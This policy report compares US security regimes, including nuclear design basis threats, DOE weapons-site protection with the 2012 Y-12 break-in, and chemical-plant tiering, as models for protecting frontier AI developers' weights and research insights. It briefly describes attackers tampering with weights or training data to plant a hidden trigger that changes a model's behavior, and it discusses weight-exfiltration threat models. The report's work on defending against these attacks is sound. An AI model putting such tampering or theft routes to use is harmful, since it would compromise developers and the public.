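# Defense, Chemical, Biological and Weapons-Site Security Rules as Models for Securing AI Developers

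## What it means for a government to specify the adversary

U.S. federal rules tell certain private operators how to protect dangerous or sensitive assets against deliberate attack. The operator is the organization that holds the asset and guards it day to day, such as a power company with a reactor or a university laboratory with a collection of pathogens. In some fields, the government also describes the attacker that the operator's defenses must stop. This description is the adversary baseline, which officials may write out in full or leave implicit in the rules.

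Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability, hold assets that criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to want. Six existing US security regimes could serve as templates for protecting these companies. They cover nuclear weapons sites, chemical plants, dangerous pathogens, companies with classified contracts, secure rooms for intelligence work, and defense contractors' computer networks. The reference point for judging the six is civilian nuclear power, which has the most explicit baseline.

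### Why operators left alone may protect too little

A company will normally guard an asset in proportion to what it stands to lose itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the firm $10 million and everyone else $1 billion, and that a $2 million security measure would cut the chance of that theft by ten percentage points. The measure would save the firm $1 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the firm does better without it. It would save the firm and everyone else combined $101 million on average. A firm can therefore underinvest in security without anyone there being careless. Liability suits could shift part of the $1 billion back onto the firm, but only as much as it can pay, and only if someone can trace the harm to the theft. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reasoning behind the seven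 US security regimes it studied, whose founders believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

Security teams may also not know how capable their attackers are. RAND (2024), a policy research institute, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, and many of those with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A team that plans from published incidents will therefore plan for weaker attackers than it may face. General cybersecurity frameworks also increasingly let each organization define its own requirements, and RAND warned that organizations can then reach wildly different ideas of what robust security takes. This matters little when a firm risks only its own money, but when a breach would hurt the public, it is a reason for the state to specify the attacker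 as well as demand good security.

### The nuclear design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, has had "design basis threats" in its regulations since 1979. NRC defines them as a general description of the attackers whom a licensee's protection system must be able to defeat. One covers sabotage that would release radiation, and the other covers theft of material usable in a weapon. *Purpose and scope*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), contains the current wording. It describes attackers who are dedicated, have military training, know which equipment to hit, and are willing to kill or die. They attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances, with silenced automatic weapons and explosives. An insider helps them, perhaps only by giving them information, or perhaps by disabling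 alarms and joining the fight. Licensees must also plan for vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat, and "A cyber attack," which the entry doesn't describe further. The public text doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

The Commission, not the licensee, writes this document. NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, the final rule of 2007, put into general regulation requirements similar to those it had imposed by order in April 2003. The agency reviews the threats regularly and revises them when it sees the danger change. The licensee must then show that its defenses would hold. Under the eCFR, for instance, companies with large enough quantities of weapons-usable material must maintain a protection system designed against the stated threats and offering "high assurance" that their activities pose no unreasonable risk. The regulator and licensee can argue about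 whether a given fence, guard force and response plan would beat the attackers, but the description of the attackers is already settled. NRC rules do not, however, require a private licensee to defeat an enemy state.

### Baselines without a portrait of the attacker

Few regimes go as far as specifying the adversary. A government can instead name a few attack scenarios and have each operator assess how severe they would be at its own site. It can list dangerous materials and impose duties on whoever holds them, mark certain classes of information, or bar certain kinds of people from access. It can specify how a room must be built, including its walls and doors. It can also give the operator a list of computer security controls and check each one.

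Some of these methods never describe an attacker, though most of them assume one. A specification for a wall makes sense only against an intruder with certain tools and a certain amount of time before guards arrive. Whoever wrote it had such an intruder in mind, but the company that pours the concrete may never learn who it was. When attackers improve, officials who have a written description of the threat can see which part is out of date, while those who have only a list of controls must first work out what the list was for. But publishing the description also shows attackers what the defenses do not cover, which is presumably why the public NRC text leaves out the numbers.

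The government also chooses how much freedom the operator gets in meeting the baseline. A prescriptive standard names the security measure and how to carry it out. Current NRC rules, for example, require licensees to conduct annual audits of the federally certified laboratories that test their workers' drug samples. A performance standard sets the result and leaves the means to the operator, as the "high assurance" duty does. RAND warned that an operator can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can draw attention away from the operator's particular weaknesses and toward the checklist.

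The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would shift physical security at nuclear reactors from prescriptive rules toward performance-based criteria. The agency estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and spent fuel storage, would save industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, and maintains that it would not weaken protection against credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes the proposal as a way to save reactor owners money and predicts that it would let them dramatically weaken their defenses.

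Much of the disagreement is about who will judge the result. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that an audit took place, but deciding whether a novel arrangement of sensors and guards gives "high assurance" takes experienced people. The NRC has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quoted Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that the departures included the agency's most senior and experienced staff. An AI security regulator that chose performance standards would need comparable expertise from its first day.

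### What an AI developer has to protect

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. To produce them, the developer spends money on data, computing power and research. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights avoids this spending but still needs hardware to run the model and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. Running the model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or piece of a word). The developer's monitoring and restrictions on use do not apply to the stolen copy.

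Someone who steals a cylinder of chlorine leaves a gap on the rack. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, and the developer's service runs on as before, so a stock check would find nothing wrong. The developer has to catch the copying itself, in access logs or outgoing traffic. Size helps here, since the files of a frontier model run to terabytes and are hard to move quietly. Commerce pulls the other way: customers want the model online at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. And no one can recall a copy once it spreads. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, pointing to incidents at Meta and at the French developer Mistral. (Developers that publish their weights on purpose have, of course, no secret left to guard.)

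Model weights are easier to secure than the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the latter in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They note that between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language performance about every eight months. They illustrate the effect of theft with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Using a stolen idea takes computers and engineers, so a thief without them might do better to sell it.

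These insights are found in training code, in documents and chat messages, and in researchers' heads, and some are tiny. Participants in a workshop behind the study thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their defense on dividing the information into compartments, so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels, this means sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the highest, it means cleared staff, a ban on working across the most sensitive compartments, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The experts they consulted disagreed about physical protections. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed or electromagnetically shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from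 intelligence mostly thought them essential against a capable state.

Tampering is also a threat. An attacker who can alter the weights or the training data may leave the developer running a model that behaves normally until a particular cue changes its behavior. Protecting integrity means preventing such tampering, or at least detecting it. The 2024 study set integrity aside to concentrate on theft, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers both. It describes facilities for running trained models behind strict partitions and data links that physically carry traffic in only one direction. The designers think developers could build these facilities today from proven technology, though the drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software.

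### RAND's scales of attackers and defenses

The 2024 RAND study sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which are the closest thing AI security has to a design basis threat. Each level describes the staff, time and money behind a single operation, and includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions for insights.

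| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; skilled hackers firing at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
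| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from cyber, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
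| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize most |

The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND grouped insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because robust defense against either takes similar investment.

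Security levels SL1 to SL5 match this scale. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 crime syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber powers. The claim for SL5 is weaker. Such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber powers. Each level adds measures to those of the level below. At SL2 the developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3 it gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that resists copying. At SL4 it isolates the storage and uses hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave.

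To match security measures to attackers, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. With help from experts, it scored how feasible each would be, from 1 to 5, for each class of attacker against an average technology company. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1, with adjustments for such things as the need for overlapping defenses. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain at the top, where a government would most want to rely on it. RAND offers the levels as nonbinding information for security teams and says it did not intend to write a complete standard. A state that wanted to use them would still have to decide which developers must meet which level, and by when.

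### Questions to put to each regime

Existing regimes have had to settle that kind of detail in law and in practice. Five questions make them comparable with one another and with what an AI developer would need:

1. Who names the adversary? It may be the regulator, an intelligence agency or the operator, and in some regimes nobody does.
2. What triggers coverage? A license, a quantity of material or a government contract can each bring an operator in, and each leaves different companies out.
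3. Who vets the people with access, and against what information? An employer can call references but cannot search intelligence files.
4. Who approves the defenses, and does anyone attack them to see whether they work?
5. What happens when an operator fails? The answer may be a fine, a lost contract, an order to stop work, or very little.

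## Nuclear weapons sites: graded protection and the 2012 Y-12 break-in

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites where the United States designs, builds and dismantles nuclear weapons, and hires companies to run them. Contractors also recruit, train and arm the guards, and operate the alarms, cameras and fences. DOE makes its security rules binding on contractors by writing them into their contracts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside DOE, oversees most of the weapons work. Congress created it in 1999, soon after a presidential advisory board described the department's weapons laboratories as "science at its best" and "security at its worst."

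The government decides which attackers the guards at these sites must defeat, and it also pays for the guards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Security* (2014) that NNSA's yearly budget for physical security rose from about $360 million in fiscal 2001 to $728 million in fiscal 2008, and that guards generally took around 60 percent of it. Requiring guards to defeat a larger attacking force therefore raises payroll costs. Because DOE must pay to meet its own requirements, it has a standing reason to keep them modest.

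### Sorting material by what a thief could do with it

DOE sorts plutonium and highly enriched uranium into four categories by quantity and form. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) lists three kinds of material that fall into Category I, the highest, in specified quantities: assembled weapons and test devices; pure products, such as metal, that someone could recast; and high-grade compounds and solutions. These are in rough order of attractiveness to a thief, since a finished weapon needs the least further work. Material in Categories II to IV cannot produce a nuclear explosion by itself, but guards must still protect it because a thief could scatter it as a poison or collect enough small lots to reach a Category I quantity.

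From 2003, the department's threat policy tied the type of asset, and what attackers would probably want to do with it, to one of three protection strategies:

- **Denial of access.** Guards must stop the attackers before they can touch the material. DOE may require this where intruders could build and set off a crude bomb on the spot, which it calls an improvised nuclear device.
- **Denial of task.** Attackers may get as far as the asset, but guards must stop them before they finish the job, such as carrying off a weapon.
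- **Containment with recapture.** Attackers must not leave the site with the material, and a special response team must take it back quickly.

DOE describes the attackers in a classified policy, its own design basis threat, which it has traditionally based on an intelligence-agency assessment called the Postulated Threat. The policy covers terrorists, criminals, spies, disgruntled employees and violent activists, and it routinely assumes that an insider helps the terrorists. Terrorist groups are generally the most demanding of these threats, so DOE designs the defenses around them.

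Each site then tests itself against the policy. Specialists, including US Special Forces, look for weaknesses. Computer models simulate attacks, and in force-on-force exercises the guards fight mock battles against a team playing the terrorists. An equation compares the attackers' capabilities with the effectiveness of the defenses and rates the risk high, medium or low. A site security plan records how much of that risk DOE and the contractor have agreed to accept. When GAO described the system in 2004, DOE field offices also surveyed each contractor's security every year, and a separate DOE inspection office visited the Category I sites about every 18 months.

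Much of this is public, including the broad definition of Category I, the three strategies and the budgets. DOE classifies the number of attackers, their weapons and tactics, the numerical risk values and the site plans. Outsiders can therefore see that the department has changed its baseline, and often what the change cost, but they cannot check whether the new number of attackers is sensible.

### Twenty years of changing baselines

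At the time of the September 11, 2001 attacks, a 1999 policy required every DOE site with Category I material to be able to defeat the same hypothetical, fairly small group of terrorists. DOE officials saw immediately that the policy was obsolete, but they took 21 months to replace it.

The intelligence agencies caused part of the delay by delivering their new assessment in January 2003, nine months late, after sharp debates about how large future terrorist groups would be and what it would take to stop them. DOE's own procedure added to the delay. The department normally allows 60 days for comments on a draft policy and another 60 to settle disagreements, and this policy went through four drafts. Officials at all levels told GAO that concern about money played a large part. Some called the result the "funding basis threat," meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend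 against.

The May 2003 policy raised the number of attackers that every Category I site had to prepare for, and set it substantially higher for sites holding complete weapons than for sites holding only plutonium or uranium. The number for the weapons sites was still only about the low end of the intelligence estimate, and the number for the others was about what DOE had used in the early 1980s. The department's security office argued that the estimate described a worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas DOE needed the most credible threat inside the United States over about five. It also argued that weapons were the more attractive target. The department's inspectors objected that if terrorists could improvise a nuclear explosion at a site, the worst outcome there was the same as at a weapons site, so the defenses should match. GAO found the inspectors' view more persuasive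 and asked DOE to reconsider.

The sites raised their alert levels within hours of the September 11 attacks, which cost each site between $18,000 and $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. Most sites never tested the added measures with the usual models and mock battles, so they did not know how well the measures worked. The overtime tired the guards and cut into their training, and one site put off buying weapons that could stop armored vehicles. In October 2001, the Secretary of Energy also ordered every site to move to a denial strategy. Some sites estimated that full compliance would cost them from $30 million to $200 million, and sites did not finish carrying out the order, partly because they disagreed about what it meant.

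DOE gave sites until the end of fiscal 2006 to meet the new baseline, but most told GAO that they would need two to five years, given enough money. GAO concluded that some sites should be considered at higher risk under the new policy than under the old one. The department now assumed a stronger attacker, though the sites' fences and guards had not got worse.

By the time the slowest sites could have caught up, DOE had revised the policy three more times. It issued a new *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* in October 2004 and replaced it with another version in November 2005. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, claims that the 2005 version weakened the 2004 one because protecting scattered material had proved too expensive. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) repeats a nickname for the 2005 version, the "Dollar-Based Threat."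 GAO's 2014 account, however, describes the revisions after 2001 as increasingly demanding. Both versions are secret, so readers without clearance cannot check which account is right.

In August 2008, the department dropped the name "design basis threat." DOE's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008), numbered Order 470.3B, lowered some requirements and gave sites more freedom to design their own defenses. According to GAO, the policy reflected updated intelligence about what attackers could do. POGO, relying partly on unnamed sources, pointed out that it followed a failed security test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that April, and that DOE had exempted Livermore from the current standards as a "non-enduring site." These explanations are compatible, since the intelligence may have improved just when the department badly wanted to plan for a smaller attacking force. POGO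 recommended removing the material from sites that DOE could not defend. The department eventually did this at Sandia National Laboratories, which gave up its Category I material in 2008, and at Livermore, which did so in 2012.

A further cut looked likely in 2011, when DOE and the Defense Department jointly assessed terrorists as less capable than the 2008 policy assumed. DOE began drafting a revision. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for weapons, had not yet fully complied with the 2008 policy. In December 2011, NNSA's security chief told Y-12 to stop working toward full compliance, because the expected revision would probably make the expense unnecessary. Seven months later, protesters broke in, and DOE stopped drafting the revision.

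DOE restored the old name in Order 470.3C, *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016), approved that November. In its notice proposing to replace the 2008 policy, DOE cited new intelligence that called for adjusting the numbers and capabilities of the attackers, but it did not say whether to raise or lower them. The department amended the order in September 2020 and again in February 2024. The second amendment, DOE's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024), was the current version in spring 2024. It has a secret version and a sensitive but unclassified one, and DOE posts neither online. Hojnacke (2023), in *Office of Security Policy Update*, told a contractors' group that the department assigns assets to numbered protection levels under the order.

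DOE's process for writing security orders is still slow. The team drafting the order on fences, guards and locks, which accompanies the threat policy, met for over two years and received more than 2,500 comments before the Deputy Secretary signed the order in August 2021 (Golden 2023, *Physical Protection (DOE O 473.1A)*).

Slow revision of the written threat baseline matters because contractors prepare for the threats it lists. When DOE's Inspector General looked at small drones, guard contractors' managers said they would generally train and test against them only after the department had named drones as a means of attack, according to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site. DOE replied that it was working on the first amendment to Order 470.3C. A written baseline gives contractors a clear duty, but also a defensible reason to ignore threats it does not yet include.

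### The night of July 28, 2012

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country. Its most sensitive building, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, stands inside a zone of fences, sensors and cameras. Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed got through that zone and were charged (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) described them as an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists.

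According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the three intruders cut a hole in the outermost fence early in the morning, and alarms went off. An officer stationed inside the building, close to where they were entering, checked the zone with a pan-and-zoom camera. NNSA rules forbade using such a camera for this purpose unless the operator locked it in position, partly because an intruder can see where it is pointing. The camera picked up the intruders, two of whom were already inside the zone and cutting the next fence, but the officer didn't notice them on the screen. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

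The fixed camera that should have covered that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the public report does not name, was also broken, and no one could tell the investigators for how long. If that feature had worked, it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the zone.

The three cut through a third fence, reached the building, defaced it, and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. They later said that workers often turned up at night without warning, although site managers said there was a process for approving such work. A supervisor eventually used a cell phone to send a patrol officer, though site rules made the encrypted radio the primary channel. The officer drove up, stayed in the vehicle to answer another call, and noticed the trespassers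 only when they walked over and surrendered. He then got out but did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor arrived and took control, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area. Armored vehicles and tactical teams deployed only after the lockdown.

### How the defenses had decayed

Contractor managers and federal officials received a list of the broken equipment every day. Y-12 had classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical," which allowed repairs to wait. DOE required work on critical items to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no time limit. Y-12 had an informal target of five to ten days, which a senior contractor official called a goal, not a requirement. When staff tested a device, they checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its features worked.

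Instead of making repairs, the site used what it called compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever a faulty sensor raised an alarm. Such stopgaps are reasonable for a night or two, but at Y-12 they accumulated, and one federal official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that cost considerations could make them permanent. A senior NNSA official thought that the stopgaps and frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent. Nobody had assessed the combined effect of the faults on any one part of the site.

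Money was also short. Before the uranium building was completed in 2008, NNSA dropped a plan for an extra barrier to slow intruders. Some officials blamed the budget for that decision, while another considered the building strong enough without the barrier. Maintenance workers had to install an $85 million package of new security technology without extra staff, so the repair backlog grew. After NNSA told the site to plan for less security funding, the guard company ended nightly patrols inside the area, reduced roving patrols and prepared to cut 70 jobs.

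Dividing the work between two companies made the security problems worse. B&W Y-12 ran the plant and was responsible for its cameras and alarms. WSI Oak Ridge, under a separate contract with NNSA, supplied the guards who depended on them. WSI had raised many concerns about the new technology, but B&W's project manager deferred many of them as enhancements for another department to handle later. Years earlier, the site had installed 90 concrete barriers with gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons, because the guard company had not passed on the correct measurements before construction. The split cannot be the whole explanation, because NNSA also hired a separate guard company at its Nevada site, and a DOE review after the break-in found that the risks behind it were not prevalent at other Category I sites.

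Federal oversight might have caught all this, but NNSA had deliberately reduced it. Between 2009 and 2012, officials who considered security rules burdensome and inspections excessive moved toward what insiders called "hands-off, eyes-on" oversight, in which contractors would monitor themselves through "contractor assurance systems" and federal staff would watch the data. DOE's independent inspectors replaced their comprehensive visits with narrower ones. Reviewers identified $53 million in potential savings from the reforms, and Livermore estimated that relaxing one rule about locking up papers could save up to $48.5 million a year in lost working time. But GAO found little hard data on what the reforms as a whole achieved.

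At Y-12, the contractor's system didn't track false alarms or repair times, yet NNSA had certified it. The federal site office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA rated the contractors highly because of those reports. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the best-performing sites. When the DOE Office of Inspector General asked why no one had insisted on repairs, federal officials said that under the new system they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified a fault and put a stopgap in place. In March 2012, federal staff watching a self-inspection objected that the contractor was testing motion sensors too weakly and had in effect exempted itself from the rules, but other NNSA officials overruled them.

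### After the break-in

NNSA suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 for two weeks and gave B&W Y-12 thirty days to explain why it should keep its contract. The agency also canceled the planned job cuts and put the guards under B&W, so that one company was responsible for both the people and the equipment. Within a day, the site reclassified its cameras as critical. By late August, it had started repairs on most of the critical equipment and finished many of them, though one repaired camera failed again within days.

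DOE then sent inspectors to test the guards, and on August 29 one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a WSI patrol vehicle. Many employees, including officers of the guard force, had received the questions and answers. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators found no proof of intent to cheat but doubted the credibility of contractors who denied it. NNSA's instructions were partly to blame. The email that sent out the test asked for comments on the questions and did not explain in detail how to keep them secret, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*. In 2004, the Inspector General had found that two guards at the site saw computer simulations of a performance test in advance. The office had also received reports of similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the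 mid-1980s.

Change at headquarters was less orderly. NNSA began withdrawing the looser security policies it had written for itself and restoring DOE's. It split its security office in two in 2013 and started its own inspections, then discontinued them and merged the two offices in early 2014. Its Administrator and security chief left their posts, and several successors served only as acting officials. Some officials described the period to GAO as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional." The leader of NNSA's task force on the break-in testified to a House subcommittee in March 2013 that the agency's leaders had let a culture develop that put cost containment ahead of security. The task force had asked for a long-term plan before any reorganization, but NNSA reorganized twice without one.

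POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes an Inspector General audit from August 2015, three years after the break-in. The audit found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million upgrading its security systems, but that they were still so poor that managers and outside experts saw a need for "extensive reengineering."

### A strong baseline and a weak defense at an AI developer

The Y-12 break-in shows that defenses designed for a strong attacker can fail against a weaker one. The site's planners prepared for an enemy with military skills and automatic weapons, but three people with cutting tools and a hammer got through the outer defenses because a camera was broken and guards ignored alarms. A frontier AI developer could fail in the same way if a government required it to meet SL4 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers and,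 by assumption, all weaker attackers. The developer could build isolated storage for its weights to keep out a foreign intelligence service, then lose them to a disgruntled employee because nobody read the alerts. The adversary named in the requirement determines what the developer builds, but whether those defenses keep working depends on repairs, staffing and people's willingness to act on warnings.

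The trespassers never reached the uranium. DOE sites use layers of protection, partly in case one fails, and the intruders did not breach the building's walls. They gave themselves up without trying to get in, so the break-in did not test the vault or how guards would have responded to an armed assault. On this view, the outer layers failed but the uranium remained protected, as the layered design intended.

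That is a fair defense of the building but a weaker defense of the site. A wall delays intruders, which helps only if guards know they are under attack and use the time to respond. The same guards who missed the intruders at the fence would have had to respond at the wall. The layers were less independent than they looked, because several relied on people who had learned to distrust the alarms.

AI developers can also delay a thief with SL4's hardware cap on outgoing data. If a model's weights came to two terabytes and the cap were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days. That is a long time for a thief to go unnoticed, but monitoring can fail for longer, as the fixed camera at Y-12 did for six months. DOE's third strategy, containment with recapture, relies on guards who can surround a building and take back stolen plutonium. A developer that misses the theft has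 no such option, because nobody can take back every copy of a file. A regulator would therefore need to require denial of access or denial of task for weights.

The more useful part of the DOE model may be how a good site applied it. NNSA's Pantex plant in Texas, under the same department and the same threat policy, classed its cameras as critical and needed federal approval for compensatory measures, or workarounds. An AI regulator could copy both practices cheaply. It could set repair times for the few controls that all the others depend on, and require its own approval for any workaround that lasts longer than, say, a week. It would also need to have its own testers attack the developer's systems without warning, and to keep the scenarios secret from the people being tested.

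DOE owned and funded Y-12, so it could stop operations, move the guards to another company and threaten to end the contract. A government has no such power over a private AI developer unless a law or contract creates it. But the government would not have to pay for the developer's guards, which removes one of the pressures that produced the "funding basis threat." The developer would have its own reasons to argue for planning against a smaller threat, and officials who depended on its assessments would find it hard to disagree.

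### Grading a developer's models

A developer typically has several models: one in training, those that serve customers, smaller and cheaper versions, and retired ones. Protecting all of them as heavily as the most dangerous one would waste money and slow ordinary work. Under DOE's approach, the developer would grade each model by the harm its theft could cause. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid would be in the top category. A model no more capable than those anyone can download would need only as much protection as the developer's commercial interest justifies.

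DOE's rule about small lots also applies to model weights. Part of a model's weights may be useless alone, as a Category III quantity of uranium is, but a thief who takes one part from each of several machines may end up with the whole model. The protection grade should therefore depend on what the parts add up to. The counterpart of attractiveness is how much work the thief would still have to do. A finished model that runs on ordinary hardware is worth more to most thieves than a half-trained one, although a state with its own engineers and computers could finish the training.

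AI developers would also face the dispute over improvised nuclear devices. A company might defend its famous flagship model against a state but defend an obscure internal research model with the same dangerous abilities only against criminals, reasoning that fewer people know to steal it. GAO's argument against DOE applies here. If the worst outcomes are equal, a guess about which model attackers prefer is a poor reason to defend the obscure one less, particularly when an insider can tell them about it.

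Plutonium is in one respect easier to grade than an AI model, because its physical properties are well known and change very slowly. A model's grade can fall when a rival publishes something equally capable, or rise when users discover an ability that the developer's tests missed. Officials would have to regrade models often and decide much faster than DOE did. In April 2004, almost a year after DOE created the special status for sites where terrorists might improvise a bomb, the Secretary of Energy had still not decided which sites had it. Developers release new models in less time than that. Whoever assigns the grade also needs independent evidence of what the model can do, because a developer that tests and grades its own model is deciding how much it has to spend on security.

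Moving material out of weak sites let DOE defend fewer places. A developer can delete spare copies of its most dangerous model far more easily than DOE can truck plutonium across the country. It could confine the remaining copies to a few well-protected data centers, though this would somewhat reduce speed and capacity for customers. Grading will save the developer money only if the lower-graded models run on separate systems. If an engineer's account opens both the retired model and the newest one, an attacker needs to beat only the weaker defenses to reach both.

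## Chemical plants: sorting facilities by risk under CFATS

Unlike the Department of Energy, which grades material that the government owns, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) graded private property under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) from 2007 to 2023. DHS identified the chemical plants, warehouses and laboratories where a terrorist could do the most harm, sorted them into four tiers, and required their owners to protect them accordingly.

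The neighbors of a chemical plant bear much of the risk of an attack on it. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published on September 8, 2026, cites a DHS estimate that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals. Most of the companies that run these facilities had no security contract with the government, so DHS needed a statute to regulate them, and Congress passed one in 2006. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the CFATS program in its later years.

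### From a list of chemicals to a tier

DHS began by listing chemicals that terrorists might want. Its staff could not assess millions of chemicals one by one, so they drew partly on lists that other federal agencies already kept, as CISA recounts. DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) sets out the final list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest." Each has a threshold quantity and a label for the kind of harm it could do, and usually a minimum concentration as well. Release chemicals could poison, burn or blow up the surrounding area. Thieves could turn theft or diversion chemicals into weapons. Sabotage chemicals become dangerous when someone mixes them with a common substance such as water.

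One chemical can have two thresholds. Chlorine counts as a release hazard at 2,500 pounds and as a theft hazard at 500, presumably because it takes a lot of gas to form a cloud that drifts off the site, while a thief can choose where to release a smaller amount.

Suppose a small distributor sells chemicals to swimming pools and workshops. The company and its stock are invented, but the thresholds below come from CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* fact sheet on the most commonly reported chemicals.

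| Chemical | Stock | Theft threshold | Release threshold | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 12 cylinders of 150 lb (1,800 lb), nearly pure | 500 lb at 9.77% | 2,500 lb at 1% | Yes, for theft only |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 2,000 lb at 30% strength | 400 lb at 35% | None listed | No, too dilute |
| Nitric acid | 350 lb at 70% strength | 400 lb at 68% | 15,000 lb at 80% | No, too little |

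Five more cylinders would bring the chlorine to 2,550 pounds and make it a release hazard as well. A public water system with the same cylinders would have been exempt from CFATS, because Congress excluded water and wastewater systems, sites already covered by maritime or nuclear security rules, and sites belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments.

The distributor had 60 days after crossing a threshold to complete an online survey called a Top-Screen. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) required a corporate officer, or someone an officer designated, to vouch for the answers. If a company failed to respond, DHS could declare it "presumptively" high-risk and order it to report. If the company still did not respond, it could face inspection, fines or closure.

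CISA then scored the facility. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* fact sheet on tiering describes three elements:

- **Consequence.** CISA modeled how a gas would spread or how far a blast would reach, using the terrain, the nearby population, and the amount and toxicity of the chemical.
- **Vulnerability.** A site scored lower if it had built-in protection, such as underground storage or containers too large to carry off easily.
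- **Threat.** Intelligence agencies supplied information about which chemicals and methods of shipping might attract terrorists.

Much of the method was secret, so the distributor could not have calculated its own score, though it could have guessed that portable cylinders would count against it. Most facilities never received a tier. GAO reports that CISA ranked about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals in 2023, or 7 percent, as high-risk. Suppose the distributor was one of them and was placed in Tier 3, where Tier 1 is the most dangerous.

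### Attack scenarios without a required adversary

Once notified of its high-risk status, the distributor had 90 days to submit a security vulnerability assessment. It had to identify its critical assets; describe threats from outsiders, insiders, and outsiders with inside help; and estimate how likely an attack was to succeed against its existing defenses.

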